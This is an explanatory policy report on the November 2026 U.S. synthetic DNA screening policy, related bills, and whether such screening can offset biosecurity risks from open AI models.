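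Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most active policy in 2026. Many companies that make DNA to order for researchers check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence comes from something dangerous. The White House issued a new national screening policy on 5 November, 15 months after its own deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It takes full effect in October 2027.

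Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems, which suppliers previously vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

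The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and two bipartisan bills could do so. One of them, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The November policy is also easier for a future president to change than a law would be, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

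Major American DNA companies support a law requiring the whole market to screen. They already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't, so the law would help them commercially as well as protect the public. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. She thinks American rules could spread further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. She also warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules and that Congress may not act.

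AI developers also have a commercial reason to favour such controls, since DNA companies and nuclear sites would bear most of the cost, but that doesn't make the controls a bad idea. In the chain model, if an open model multiplied an attempt's chance of success by 1.4 and screening halved the attacker's chance of getting an essential ingredient, the attempt would be 0.7 times as likely to succeed as before.

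But DNA screening does not restrict access to dangerous pathogens as thoroughly as guards restrict access to fissile material. It covers one kind of purchase, and would not have stopped someone like Bruce Ivins, who already worked with anthrax. The specialists who expected precautions to remove most of the added risk of a deadly epidemic assumed safeguards on AI models as well as mandatory screening, so their estimate does not show that screening could replace those safeguards.

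If open models lag the best hosted models by four months, they would match those of November 2026 by about March 2027, seven months before the new American screening policy takes full effect. Until then, a developer who publishes a model expecting physical controls to stop its misuse is relying on controls that are only partly in place.
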